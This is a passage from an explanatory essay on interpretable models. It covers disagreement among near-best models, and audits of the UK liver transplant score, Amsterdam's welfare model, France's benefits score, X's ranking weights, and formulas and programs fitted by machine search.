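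The program can also start with few cutoffs and gradually add more. On eight datasets, Heile and colleagues tracked how many inputs appeared in at least one near-best tree and how many people received conflicting predictions. The program usually found the important inputs early, but the number of people with conflicting predictions took longer to level off. A coarse set of cutoffs may therefore be enough to identify the important inputs but still miss many of the people whose outcomes depend on the exact thresholds. Heile and colleagues plot each count as a share of its final value, so their graphs don't show what share of people received conflicting predictions.

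Counting near-best trees can also exaggerate the disagreement among them. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) examined such trees for four datasets, including COMPAS, and found that many of them were the same rule written in different ways. Two trees can check the same conditions in a different order and make the same prediction for everyone.

### What would settle how common each case is

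Nobody knows whether most readable models in use are more like the Catalan scorecards or the COMPAS models. To find out, researchers would need to report the same measures for many deployed models, using data on the people those models assess. The number of people near the threshold would be especially useful, and organizations could publish it without revealing anyone's record.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as nearly equal accuracy. The COMPAS test set has just under 1,100 people, so one percentage point is about 11 of them, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Another dataset has more than 114,000 people, so the same gap there would probably mean that one model really is worse. Marx and colleagues recommend choosing the tolerance with this uncertainty in mind. They judge competing models by training error, whereas *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin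 and local prediction variability* (2026) uses test data. The performance measure matters too, since *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* found quite different amounts of disagreement with different measures.

Searches that save computation may miss too many of the competing models. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings instead of searching exactly, they measured ambiguity on the COMPAS data at 10 percent instead of 44, and discrepancy at 7 percent instead of 17. Results were better for decision trees. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared a method that needs less computation with a complete list of near-best trees on employment data, and found that it identified people with conflicting predictions well, especially if the training data also varied between runs.

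None of these studies separates the effect of the numbers from the effect of the structure. Competing trees may test different inputs, and competing scorecards may give an input zero points, which removes it from the model. Researchers could separate the two effects if they had a complete list of near-best trees. They could group the trees that test the same inputs in the same order and count the people who get conflicting predictions within a group. Those conflicts could come only from the thresholds and the predictions assigned at the ends of the branches.

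## How faults in readable public systems came to light

Researchers who count competing models start with a complete model and plenty of records. People who suspect that a public body's model treats them unfairly usually have less information. They may know the inputs but not the weights, or have the weights but no records of the people the model was used on. The histories of four public systems give some idea of what people can find out with each kind of access.

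### Cancer patients and the Transplant Benefit Score

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has used the Transplant Benefit Score since March 2018 to decide which adult on the national waiting list gets the first offer of a liver. The most urgent patients have a separate list, and livers from donors whose hearts have stopped follow other rules. Its public policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the score, and states that the patient with the highest score comes first. The list includes age, but it gives no weights and doesn't show whether being older raises or lowers a patient's score.

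The score is the number of days the patient can expect to live with the liver, minus the number without it, counting only the next five years. Both predictions come from survival regressions, in which the chance of being alive at time t is

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

S₀(t) is a reference patient's chance of surviving to time t, the x's are the ways the actual patient differs from the reference patient, and the β's are fitted coefficients. If the reference patient has an 80 percent chance of surviving a year and another patient's sum is 0.69, the exponent is 2 and that patient's chance is 0.8², or 64 percent. Expected survival is the area under the patient's survival curve over five years, so it can't exceed 1,826 days.

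Patients with liver cancer have their own equations and their own reference patient. In the original scheme, the reference patient for liver cancer was a 57-year-old man with one tumor who had joined the list in 2009. For everyone else, it was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who had joined in 2006.

Monitoring of liver offers gave the first sign of trouble. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020), the scheme's monitoring committee was concerned about how many livers were being offered to cancer patients, and in November 2019 the agency's liver advisers agreed to review the matter. Statisticians then tested different versions of the equations on 1,194 people from the waiting list and 559 donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports 14 of these simulations, including the four below. Cancer patients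 made up 21 percent of the people on the list.

| Version of the equations | Livers for which a cancer patient ranked first | Deaths, or removals because of worsening health |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme then in use | 5% | 49 |
| Newer data, earliest reference years (2006 and 2009) | 3% | 51 |
| Newer data, latest reference year (2016) | 21% | 45 |
| Version recommended to the agency | 15% | 48 |

The two versions with newer data differ only in the reference year, yet cancer patients come first seven times as often in one as in the other. The equations include the year a patient joined the list, but they use the reference year for every new patient. In 2019, a new patient with cancer was therefore treated as having joined in 2009, and one without cancer as having joined in 2006. The public list of inputs includes "year of registration", but a reader would be unlikely to guess from this that the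 choice of year could affect who gets a liver.

The statisticians' working group chose between the versions partly by how often each put cancer patients first, and rejected those that did so for less than 10 percent or more than 21 percent of livers. It also distrusted the registry's data on long waits, because few people had died on the list after the first two years, so the version it recommended uses reference curves built from published studies instead. The numbers that set cancer patients' priority relative to everyone else therefore partly reflect a judgment about how many livers cancer patients ought to get.

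The agency updated the equations in October 2022. The following March, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) published a letter in The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. They had calculated scores for simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then recalculated them with cancer added. Adding cancer lowered a patient's chance of an offer, because the equations predicted longer survival without a transplant. A small tumor roughly doubled the predicted survival. In reality, cancer patients in the first three years of the scheme were 58 percent more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or become too ill.

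The fault in the UK's liver transplant score is much like the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, except that there was no negative weight to notice. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that the score uses interpretable regressions, but having cancer moves a patient from one set of equations to the other, so no single coefficient represents cancer. They conclude that only a simulation could reveal the problem. That simulation could be as small as calculating one patient's score with each set of equations.

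Some changes to the scheme were even harder for outsiders to see. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* mentions that an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019 accidentally changed the liver scheme too. The change affected how many patients appeared on the list of offers for eight days, until the agency removed it. The review also reports that in May 2023 the agency set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still lists inpatient status as an input, without noting that it no longer counts for most patients.

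### Why the score favors older patients

The five-year limit causes a different problem. A patient group identified it in 2015 from a description of the scheme, three years before the scheme began. The developers had chosen five years because they had no data for a longer period. The group objected that the limit would understate how much younger patients stood to gain.

To see why, suppose that doctors knew exactly how long two patients would live.

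| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 1 year | 3 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 10 years | 30 years |
| True gain | 9 years | 27 years |
| Gain within the five-year limit | 4 years | 2 years |

The younger patient would gain three times as much as the older one but gets half the score. With a ten-year limit, the older patient would still be ahead by 9 to 7. The younger patient would rank higher only if the limit were more than 12 years.

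Real predictions show a similar pattern. Narayanan and colleagues note that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the first five years after a transplant. Because that figure hardly varies, the score mostly measures how soon people will die without a transplant, and the equations predict that older people will die sooner. It is reasonable to predict that a 65-year-old with a failing liver has less time than a 30-year-old, but the five-year limit leaves out the later years after a transplant that would have counted in the younger patient's favor.

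Researchers in Edinburgh measured the effect in 2024, using the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit. They compared patients in different age groups whose livers were equally diseased according to UKELD, a severity score based on blood tests.

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
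| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and continental European schemes the researchers examined did not favor either age group. The researchers also warned that the British predictions might be inaccurate because of the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data.

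By then Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, had found the problem on her own. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a Financial Times investigation published in November 2023. When Meredith asked the health service how the score worked, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She then came across a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the Lancet letter, and could see how age affected the result without having to follow the equations. Like the Austrian phone customer whose case reached the EU's highest court, she mainly wanted to know how the result depended on her own data.

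The newspaper also quoted a liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, who went too far in saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, "no matter how ill". NHS Blood and Transplant replied that in three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because they had the highest score in the country, and that another 285 had received one by other routes.

The scheme's main defense is that fewer people die waiting. Reducing those deaths was one of its original aims, along with maximizing survival from the day a patient joins the list. The agency's figures only partly support the defense. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, depending on the year. The scheme introduced national sharing as well as changing the formula. Allen, Taylor and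 colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers used to go to transplant centers by region, and each center chose the patient. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing may account for some of the improvement. Even a large fall in deaths on the list would not answer the patient group's objection, which was about the years people lose when they die young.

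The change to help cancer patients probably made matters slightly worse for young patients, because people with liver cancer tend to be older. In the simulation of the recommended version, people aged 17 to 39 received 78 livers, compared with 91 in reality, and people aged 60 or over received 252, compared with 213. The statisticians told the agency's advisers about this and still recommended the change.

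In April 2025, seven patient organizations asked the agency to review the weight given to age and to explain the algorithm openly. Their statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), says that some patients wait much longer than others and includes accounts of people too ill to work or sleep. PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people under 40. The agency's draft review followed in September. PSC Support's response, *NLOS*, says the draft recommended a simpler score based on need, a calculator for patients, and an appeals process, and advised against using age in the new scheme without some adjustment. But the charity was alarmed to read that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reports that the agency's statisticians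 were examining the effects of the recommendations in November 2025. In mid-2026, the agency's website still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the scoring system.

The five-year limit is a parameter, since someone could change it and refit the same equations. But it is part of the definition of what the equations predict, so a person who checked every coefficient would not find it. The patient group found it because they asked what the score was meant to measure.

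### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam set out to avoid surprises of this kind. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine for Smart Check, which fits an additive model with a curve for each input. The model had 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out inputs that might stand in for them, such as postal codes. It was unusually open about the model and gave the code and several versions to journalists, who describe them in Lighthouse Reports'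 *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the people it flagged, without consequences for those people, to find out which flags were mistaken. Lighthouse Reports calculated the following figures for the original model.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
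| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch people by the last, because a flag against them was more often mistaken. No choice of parameters could have made all four measures equal between the two groups, since the groups differed in how often their applications needed investigating. The city decided to equalize wrongful flags as a share of all applicants, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear that harm equally.

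No one could have produced this table just by reading the 15 curves, because nationality wasn't an input. Measuring the difference requires records of real applicants.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. Among the rest, it did the opposite. After the city retrained the model, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for that.

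In 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot. It wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men, whereas in the first test it had wrongly flagged non-Dutch people and men more often. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, reports that the model also flagged more people than the city wanted and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right people. The city ended the project in November 2023.

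Lighthouse Reports blames the excess flags on the threshold, which seems right. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. If the true share among new applicants were 7 percent, and the share in the training data exactly half, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have only about a 9 percent chance of deserving investigation, and would need a score of 0.93 for it to be more likely than not. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold alone.

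The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 12 percent of the men, a 22 percent higher rate for women would mean 117 women wrongly flagged, compared with 96 men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, but the official in charge thought it would be too hard to justify.

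The city also compared the model with its own staff, which public bodies rarely do. Caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process that had those biases and couldn't be inspected the way the model's curves could.

### The French benefits score

France's national family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households for the likelihood that it has overpaid them, and uses the scores to choose whose files to check. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code for versions of the scoring model that CNAF had used between 2010 and 2018. The model was a logistic regression, and the code included its coefficients.

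The signs of those coefficients were enough to establish the campaigners' main complaint, without data on real households. A household's score went up if it had a low income, received the minimum-income benefit, lived in a poor neighborhood or spent much of its income on rent. Unemployment and working while receiving a disability benefit also raised the score. The French model used poverty and disability explicitly, whereas Amsterdam had to measure its model's effect on groups that were not identified in its inputs.

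The signs don't show how much these conditions matter together, so La Quadrature du Net also scored invented households. Comfortable families with steady jobs got low scores, and poor families that met several of the conditions got high ones.

CNAF says that the score only selects files and that staff make every decision. It also refused to release the version then in use because, it said, people could use it to avoid checks. The campaigners' findings therefore applied to a model that CNAF had already replaced. CNAF could have tested the current one, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have since taken the agency to court, claiming that the algorithm discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities.

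The campaigners object to the target, the outcome that the agency chose to predict, and neither side needs to dispute the coefficients. French benefits for people with low or unstable incomes depend on frequent declarations under complicated rules, so mistakes are probably more common in their files. An accurate model of overpayments will then give these people higher risk scores, and changing a coefficient to lower those scores would make the model less accurate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model might use many of the same inputs, with coefficients of the same sign, and lead to letters offering money.

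### X removes its weights

CNAF withheld its current model altogether. The social network X published its code but took out the numbers.

X, then called Twitter, first released the code behind its "For You" feed in 2023. For each post, a neural network predicted how likely the user was to like it, reply to it or respond in other ways. A formula multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results, and posts with higher totals ranked higher. The documentation in the company's repository listed the weights as of April 2023.

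| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| Asking to see less, muting or blocking | −74 |
| Reporting the post | −369 |

Secondary accounts often get these values wrong. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that a reply is worth 27 reposts and that a reply the author answers is worth 75. The second figure is correct, but a reply was worth 13.5 reposts, or 27 likes.

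Even the correct ratios are easy to misread. According to the documentation, the company originally set the weights so that each kind of action would contribute about equally to the total on average. Replies are much rarer than likes, so they needed a larger weight, and a weight of 13.5 doesn't mean that they dominated the ranking.

The weights could still decide which of two posts came first. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a vacation photo, a 1 percent chance of reposting it and a 0.2 percent chance of replying. For a political provocation, the chances are 2, 0.5 and 1 percent. With the 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, the provocation ranks higher, because it scores 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.135 = 0.15 and the photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.087. The photo would rank higher if the weight on replies were below about 5.6.

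In January 2026, X released new code for ranking posts, in which a model similar to its chatbot Grok makes the predictions. X left out the weights "for security reasons". Readers can see that the system filters out posts more than a day old and which kinds of action count, but not how much each counts, so they can't tell whether a photo would rank above a provocative post. Users nevertheless posted long threads of advice based on the release, including one that recommended posting video. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had published.

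Restoring the weights would not make the feed predictable, because the trained model and its training data are also missing. The 2023 release lacked the trained network too, so it was less complete than it looked, but anyone could read its weights as a statement of what the company valued and criticize the company for them. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that any political slant in the feed no longer has to appear in the code, since a model trained on people's reactions can learn that anger keeps them on the platform. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it from the release. They would have to study the posts that real users see.

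The recommendation code Twitter released in 2023 contained labels for whether a post came from Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Readers found them almost immediately, and many concluded that the company was favoring some authors over others. The company said it used the labels only to measure how changes to the feed affected different groups, and deleted them. Readers would have needed evidence from the feed itself to show that the labels had changed anyone's ranking.

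### Systems that nobody investigated

Journalists and campaigners chose these four systems because they suspected a problem or because someone had complained. Nobody has counted the readable public models that outsiders checked and found to be sound. The four cases therefore can't show how often such models have serious faults, or how often reading a model is enough to find them.

Openness also affects which faults become known. Amsterdam handed over its code at once, while Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. As a result, the public knows Smart Check's error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants to a tenth of a percentage point. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Comparing the cities by published error rates would therefore penalize Amsterdam for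 measuring its own. The Amsterdam figures are also limited because privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records. The city ran their tests and sent back totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

It is hard to say which method deserves credit for a discovery, since groups with different knowledge may each find part of the problem. The transplant agency's committee noticed the shortage of offers to cancer patients, its statisticians used simulation to trace much of it to the reference year, and outside researchers later showed how strange the individual predictions were.

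A fairer test would start from a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew of any faults. The Dutch government keeps a public register of algorithms, and Amsterdam listed Smart Check there before the pilot. Researchers could draw readable models from the register at random. One team would get only the printed model, another a working copy, and a third the records of what happened to people. Each team would report faults without seeing the others' work. At least one team should also get a plain description of what each model predicts and why, since that was all the patient group had in 2015.

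## Do machine-made formulas and programs stay readable once fitted?

People chose the form of the liver score, the French benefits score and the formula that ranked posts on X, and a computer set at most the numbers. In symbolic regression and program synthesis, a computer chooses the form as well. The search does not guarantee that the form still means what it appears to mean once the computer has fitted the constants, though researchers call the results interpretable because they are short and use familiar symbols.

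### How symbolic regression handles constants

Symbolic regression runs one search inside another. The outer search proposes forms, such as a × x + b or a × sin(b × x), usually by altering or combining the best formulas found so far. For each form, an inner routine adjusts the constants until the formula fits the data as well as it can. The program then scores the fitted formulas and keeps the better ones. It can discard the right form at this stage if the inner routine doesn't find good constants for it. Aldeia found that more thorough fitting can make formulas more accurate, though it also somewhat increases running time and formula length.

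A longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better, so programs also score complexity. Martinek (2025), in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, describes the number of operators and operands as the common measure. By this count, 2.5 × x and 2.5037481 × x both have three symbols. The count is quick to compute and stays the same when the program refits the constants, which is convenient for comparing forms, but it ignores how much information the constants contain. The 230-digit constant that Boué fitted to stock prices would count as one symbol, like the number 2.

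The count also can't tell a familiar constant from an obscure one. Martinek gives two versions of a formula from physics:

−v₁ / (3.3356 × 10⁻⁹ × v₂ − 1)

−2.9979 × 10⁸ × v₁ / (v₂ − 2.9979 × 10⁸)

A formula can contain the speed of light or its reciprocal. The two versions are equal and about equally long, so a search has no basis for favoring either. A physicist would recognize 2.9979 × 10⁸ as the speed of light in meters per second, but probably wouldn't recognize the reciprocal. Similarly, the bell curve can come out as 0.39894 × 0.60653^(v₁²), in which 0.60653 is e^(−1/2). Martinek points out that researchers can rearrange a formula as they like, but this is easier if they know what form they are looking for.

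Such variants also make it hard to judge how well the programs work. Martinek tested two of the programs on 117 physics formulas and accepted any concise equivalent of the right answer. One found 44.7 percent of the formulas, compared with 26.7 percent in an earlier test, though part of the rise may come from other changes, such as a length limit that Martinek tailored to each problem. The other program found 69.4 percent.

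### Counting bits instead of symbols

The astrophysicists Deaglan Bartlett, Harry Desmond and Pedro Ferreira use a score that takes precision into account. Their method, Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, tries every formula up to a certain length and ranks them by description length, the number of bits needed to send the data using the formula. This total includes the bits for the formula's form, its constants and the errors left after fitting.

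If a formula has k symbols drawn from n different ones, its form takes k × log₂ n bits to record. A constant θ takes log₂(|θ|/Δ) + 1 bits, where Δ is the rounding step and the extra bit records the sign. The best rounding step is √12, or about 3.5, times the constant's standard error, which measures how uncertain a fitted number is. Finer rounding would use bits to record digits that the data can't determine.

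Here is the cost of y = 2.5 × x on three datasets that determine the constant with different precision.

| Standard error of the constant | Symbols | Bits for the form | Bits for the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

Each extra decimal digit of precision adds 3.3 bits, while the symbol count stays at three.

The same arithmetic shows whether another constant is worth adding, as in y = 2.5 × x + b. The form now has five symbols of four kinds and takes 10 bits, 5.2 more than before. Suppose the fitted b is five standard errors from zero. Stating its value takes another 1.5 bits, but with normally distributed noise it shortens the description of the errors by about 18 bits, so it is worth including. If b is only two standard errors from zero, it saves 2.9 bits, which is less than the extra symbols take.

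*rEGGression* (de França and Kronberger, 2025) lists description length among the ways to choose between formulas automatically. A reader can use it to judge roughly how many digits of a constant are worth reading, but not what those digits do. In the logistic map, for example, a growth rate that makes the map settle takes about as many bits as one that makes it chaotic.

### Redundant constants and rival formulas

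According to de França and Kronberger, many leading programs tend to produce formulas with more constants than they need, which can make the constants harder to fit. In a × (b × x + c), for example, only the products a × b and a × c matter, so a = 2, b = 3, c = 1 and a = 6, b = 1, c = ⅓ both give 6x + 2. Someone who reads b as the effect of x would get 3 from one version and 1 from the other, when the effect is 6. Multiplying out the brackets solves the problem here, but redundancy is harder to spot in a long formula.

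Formulas that really are different can also fit the same data equally well. Most programs show only the formulas that no other formula beats on both accuracy and length, which hides many that come close. De França and Kronberger built a tool that stores all the formulas a search visited and lets an expert filter them by form. An engineer who knows that a vibration dies away can ask for formulas that multiply an exponential by a cosine, even if a formula of another form fits slightly better.

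The choice of formula matters most outside the range of the data. Between 0 and 1, sin(x) and x − 0.167x³ never differ by more than 0.01. At x = 4, sin(x) is −0.76 and the cubic is −6.7.

### Inside and outside the training range

In *Complex Equation Learner*, Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) tested four programs on ten formulas they had made up, so they knew the right answers. The training data for each formula had 128 points with inputs between −2 and 2. They measured errors on new points in that range and on points between 2 and 4 units from zero.

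| True formula | Program | Mean squared error inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.48x² + 1.92x − 0.68 | EQL÷ | 0.11 | 130 |
| 2.31 × √(2.52x² − 1.52x − 2.24) | SINDy | 0.13 | 130 |
| 2.31 × √(2.52x² − 1.52x − 2.24) | PySR | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |
| One quadratic divided by another | PySR | 0.00005 | 2.1 |
| One quadratic divided by another | CEQL | 0.00000005 | 0.000001 |

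SINDy adds up terms from a fixed library and can't adjust constants inside a term, so it couldn't express this square root. Its sum approximated the curve well between −2 and 2, but outside that range its typical error was about 11, roughly as large as the true values. EQL÷, a neural network built from mathematical operations, used 43 symbols for a quadratic that can be written with 10, and its formula was still wrong. PySR, which evolves formulas, and CEQL, the new method that Garmaev and colleagues proposed, did well on most of the ten problems. The figures summarize five runs each, so a single bad run might account for PySR's 2.1.

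Garmaev and colleagues treat a low error outside the range of the fitted data as a sign that a program has found the true form, since a formula that only imitates it usually fails there. This is reasonable for made-up formulas without noise. With real measurements, even the right form has slightly wrong constants, and nobody knows the true formula to compare it with.

Even the right form leaves much of a formula's behavior undetermined. Another of the ten formulas is (0.53 − 2.94x) / (2.32x + 1.80). With the numbers blanked out, a reader can still see that the output goes to infinity where the denominator reaches zero. The constants put that point at x = −0.78, in the middle of the training range. If the 1.80 were 18.0, the point would be at x = −7.8, and someone testing only inputs between −4 and 4 would miss it.

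Garmaev and colleagues used this kind of denominator to model a vibrating steel beam. They fixed most of the form by hand, as a straight line plus a sum of terms A / ((frequency − h)² + γ). Each term peaks where the frequency equals h, so a reader can see where the beam resonates. They used the program to find how h depends on the amount of attached mass removed, which stood in for damage. The fitted formula followed the shifts of the two main peaks, near 0.75 and 1.18 kilohertz, but made the peaks slightly too low. Each term has a peak height of A/γ, and the researchers kept both constants the same at every level of damage.

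### A program that schedules a factory

Programs raise the same questions, but they also have branches. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), who made the one-line CartPole program, build programs for factory scheduling in *Scheduling That Speaks*. Each job has to pass through several machines, and the goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often choose the next job by a simple rule, such as taking the one with the shortest next step. The programs switch between such rules as conditions change.

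Here too, an outer search changes the branches and rules, and an inner search tunes the numbers. One resulting program calculates two weighted sums from five quantities between 0 and 1.

| | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | +1.00 | −1.11 |
| Machine load balance | +0.79 | −0.24 |
| Share of machines available | −0.84 | +1.66 |
| Share of operations available | +1.20 | +1.35 |
| Job remaining time balance | −0.84 | −1.98 |
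| Operation time balance | −1.84 | +1.46 |

If the first sum is above zero, the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If only the second sum is above zero, it picks the job with the fewest operations remaining. Otherwise it picks the job with the shortest next operation.

Hu and colleagues infer from the signs that the program favors jobs with the most work remaining when many operations are available and their lengths vary little. That is correct, but the signs don't show when the program switches policy. With all five quantities at 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the job with the most work goes first. If the last quantity rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.13 and the second is 0.31, so the job with the fewest operations goes first, which is nearly the opposite policy. The program switches when the last quantity reaches about 0.63, and calculating that point requires every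 number in the first column.

The constant also affects how often each branch applies. If the five quantities varied independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the first branch would apply about 62 percent of the time. Changing its constant from 1 to 0 would cut this to about 16 percent without changing the signs of the five weights. In a real factory the quantities aren't spread evenly, so even someone who knew all the weights and constants would need records to tell which branch usually applies.

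The names can mislead as well. Hu and colleagues define machine load balance as the gap between the highest and lowest load, divided by the highest, so it is zero when the loads are equal and close to one when they are very unequal. They asked ChatGPT to explain the program, and its summary includes the claim that the first rule applies when "resources are balanced". That is right for jobs and operations but backwards for machines, since the weight of +0.79 means that unequal loads favor the first rule. Hu and colleagues suggest checking such explanations against the signs of the coefficients, but a checker who relied on the name would see a plus sign next to "balance" and approve the mistake.

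On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the programs' schedules took about 9 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with about 18 percent for the best single rule on each problem. But Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem, and nobody has tested whether factory staff can predict what one will do. Hu and colleagues call studies with people a valuable step for future work. In their paper on DiPRL, the method behind the CartPole program, they also leave such studies for later, and they warn that people may trust a program too much because its syntax is readable, even if nobody has validated its behavior.

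The DiPRL paper also gives an example of how closely fitted numbers depend on a program's structure. An older method trains a weighted blend of many programs, then keeps only the most likely one. When a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, the blend earned an average reward of 363. The extracted program earned −506, and further tuning raised that only to −224. The numbers in its branches had been fitted to work alongside other branches that had since been removed. DiPRL gradually narrows the blend to one program during training, and its final program earned 220.

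### Letting a language model write the program

Language models can write control programs, but they tend to guess at the constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a separate optimizer to set them. A language model writes a program, and software replaces every number in it with a placeholder. The optimizer then makes 100 attempts to improve the numbers, trying random changes in a simulation and keeping those that raise the reward. The best programs go into the next prompt, and the language model tries to improve on them.

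They compared this with a search in which the language model chose the numbers too. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

| Task | Language model chooses the numbers | Optimizer tunes the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 533 | 591 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Make a flat two-legged robot run | 159 | 252 |
| Make a four-legged robot walk | 62 | 181 |
| Make a Unitree A1 robot walk backward | 34 | 153 |

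Tuning helped on every task, and on the last two it roughly tripled or quadrupled the reward. Searches with tuning also reached a given score in far fewer rounds of writing. This suggests that searches without tuning discard good programs because of bad constants. However, the table compares the best programs from two separate searches, and those programs may differ in structure, so it doesn't show how much tuning would improve any one program. The language model was also small, at seven billion parameters, and a stronger model might guess better.

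All five final programs have fewer than 35 lines. The pendulum program is a good example of a readable one, because a reader can recognize its strategy even with the numbers blanked out. When the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the program pushes in the direction of the swing, which builds up speed. Closer to upright, it balances the pendulum using the angle and the speed.

The program for catching the ball is just as easy to read but misleading. It always corrects both the cup's horizontal and vertical positions, but with the numbers blanked out, it would appear to make each correction only when the ball and cup are far enough apart. Each correction depends on an absolute difference exceeding a threshold, and the tuned thresholds are −12.071 and −7.763. An absolute difference can't be negative, so both conditions always hold.

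One of the walking programs probably has a larger fault of this kind. It has three branches with different sets of movements, and runs the first whenever a measure of the body's uprightness is below 1.131. In the standard version of this task, that measure is the cosine of the robot's tilt, which never exceeds 1. If Bosio and colleagues used the standard version, the other two branches never run. Optimizing only for reward doesn't penalize such thresholds, and a complexity score based on symbols would still count the unused branches. A computer could easily find them, as it can idle conditions in decision trees, if given the range of each input.

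### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with people are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues looked for a substitute (*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, 2025). They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate large neural networks on tasks such as CartPole, walking robots and Atari games. The policies were weighted sums, small neural networks, ordinary decision trees, and decision trees that test weighted sums.

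They rewrote the policies as plain Python, with every multiplication and comparison written out, because policies of the same type got almost the same scores in their original form, whatever their size. They then measured the time each program needs to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. Lipton distinguished these two kinds of effort, and the time measure resembles the count of operations that Slack and colleagues had used.

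Trees were more interpretable than neural networks on the time measure, since a decision uses only one path through the tree. On the size measure, neural networks could be more interpretable than trees with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between reward and readability was a small neural network for landing a simulated spacecraft and a tree for Pong.

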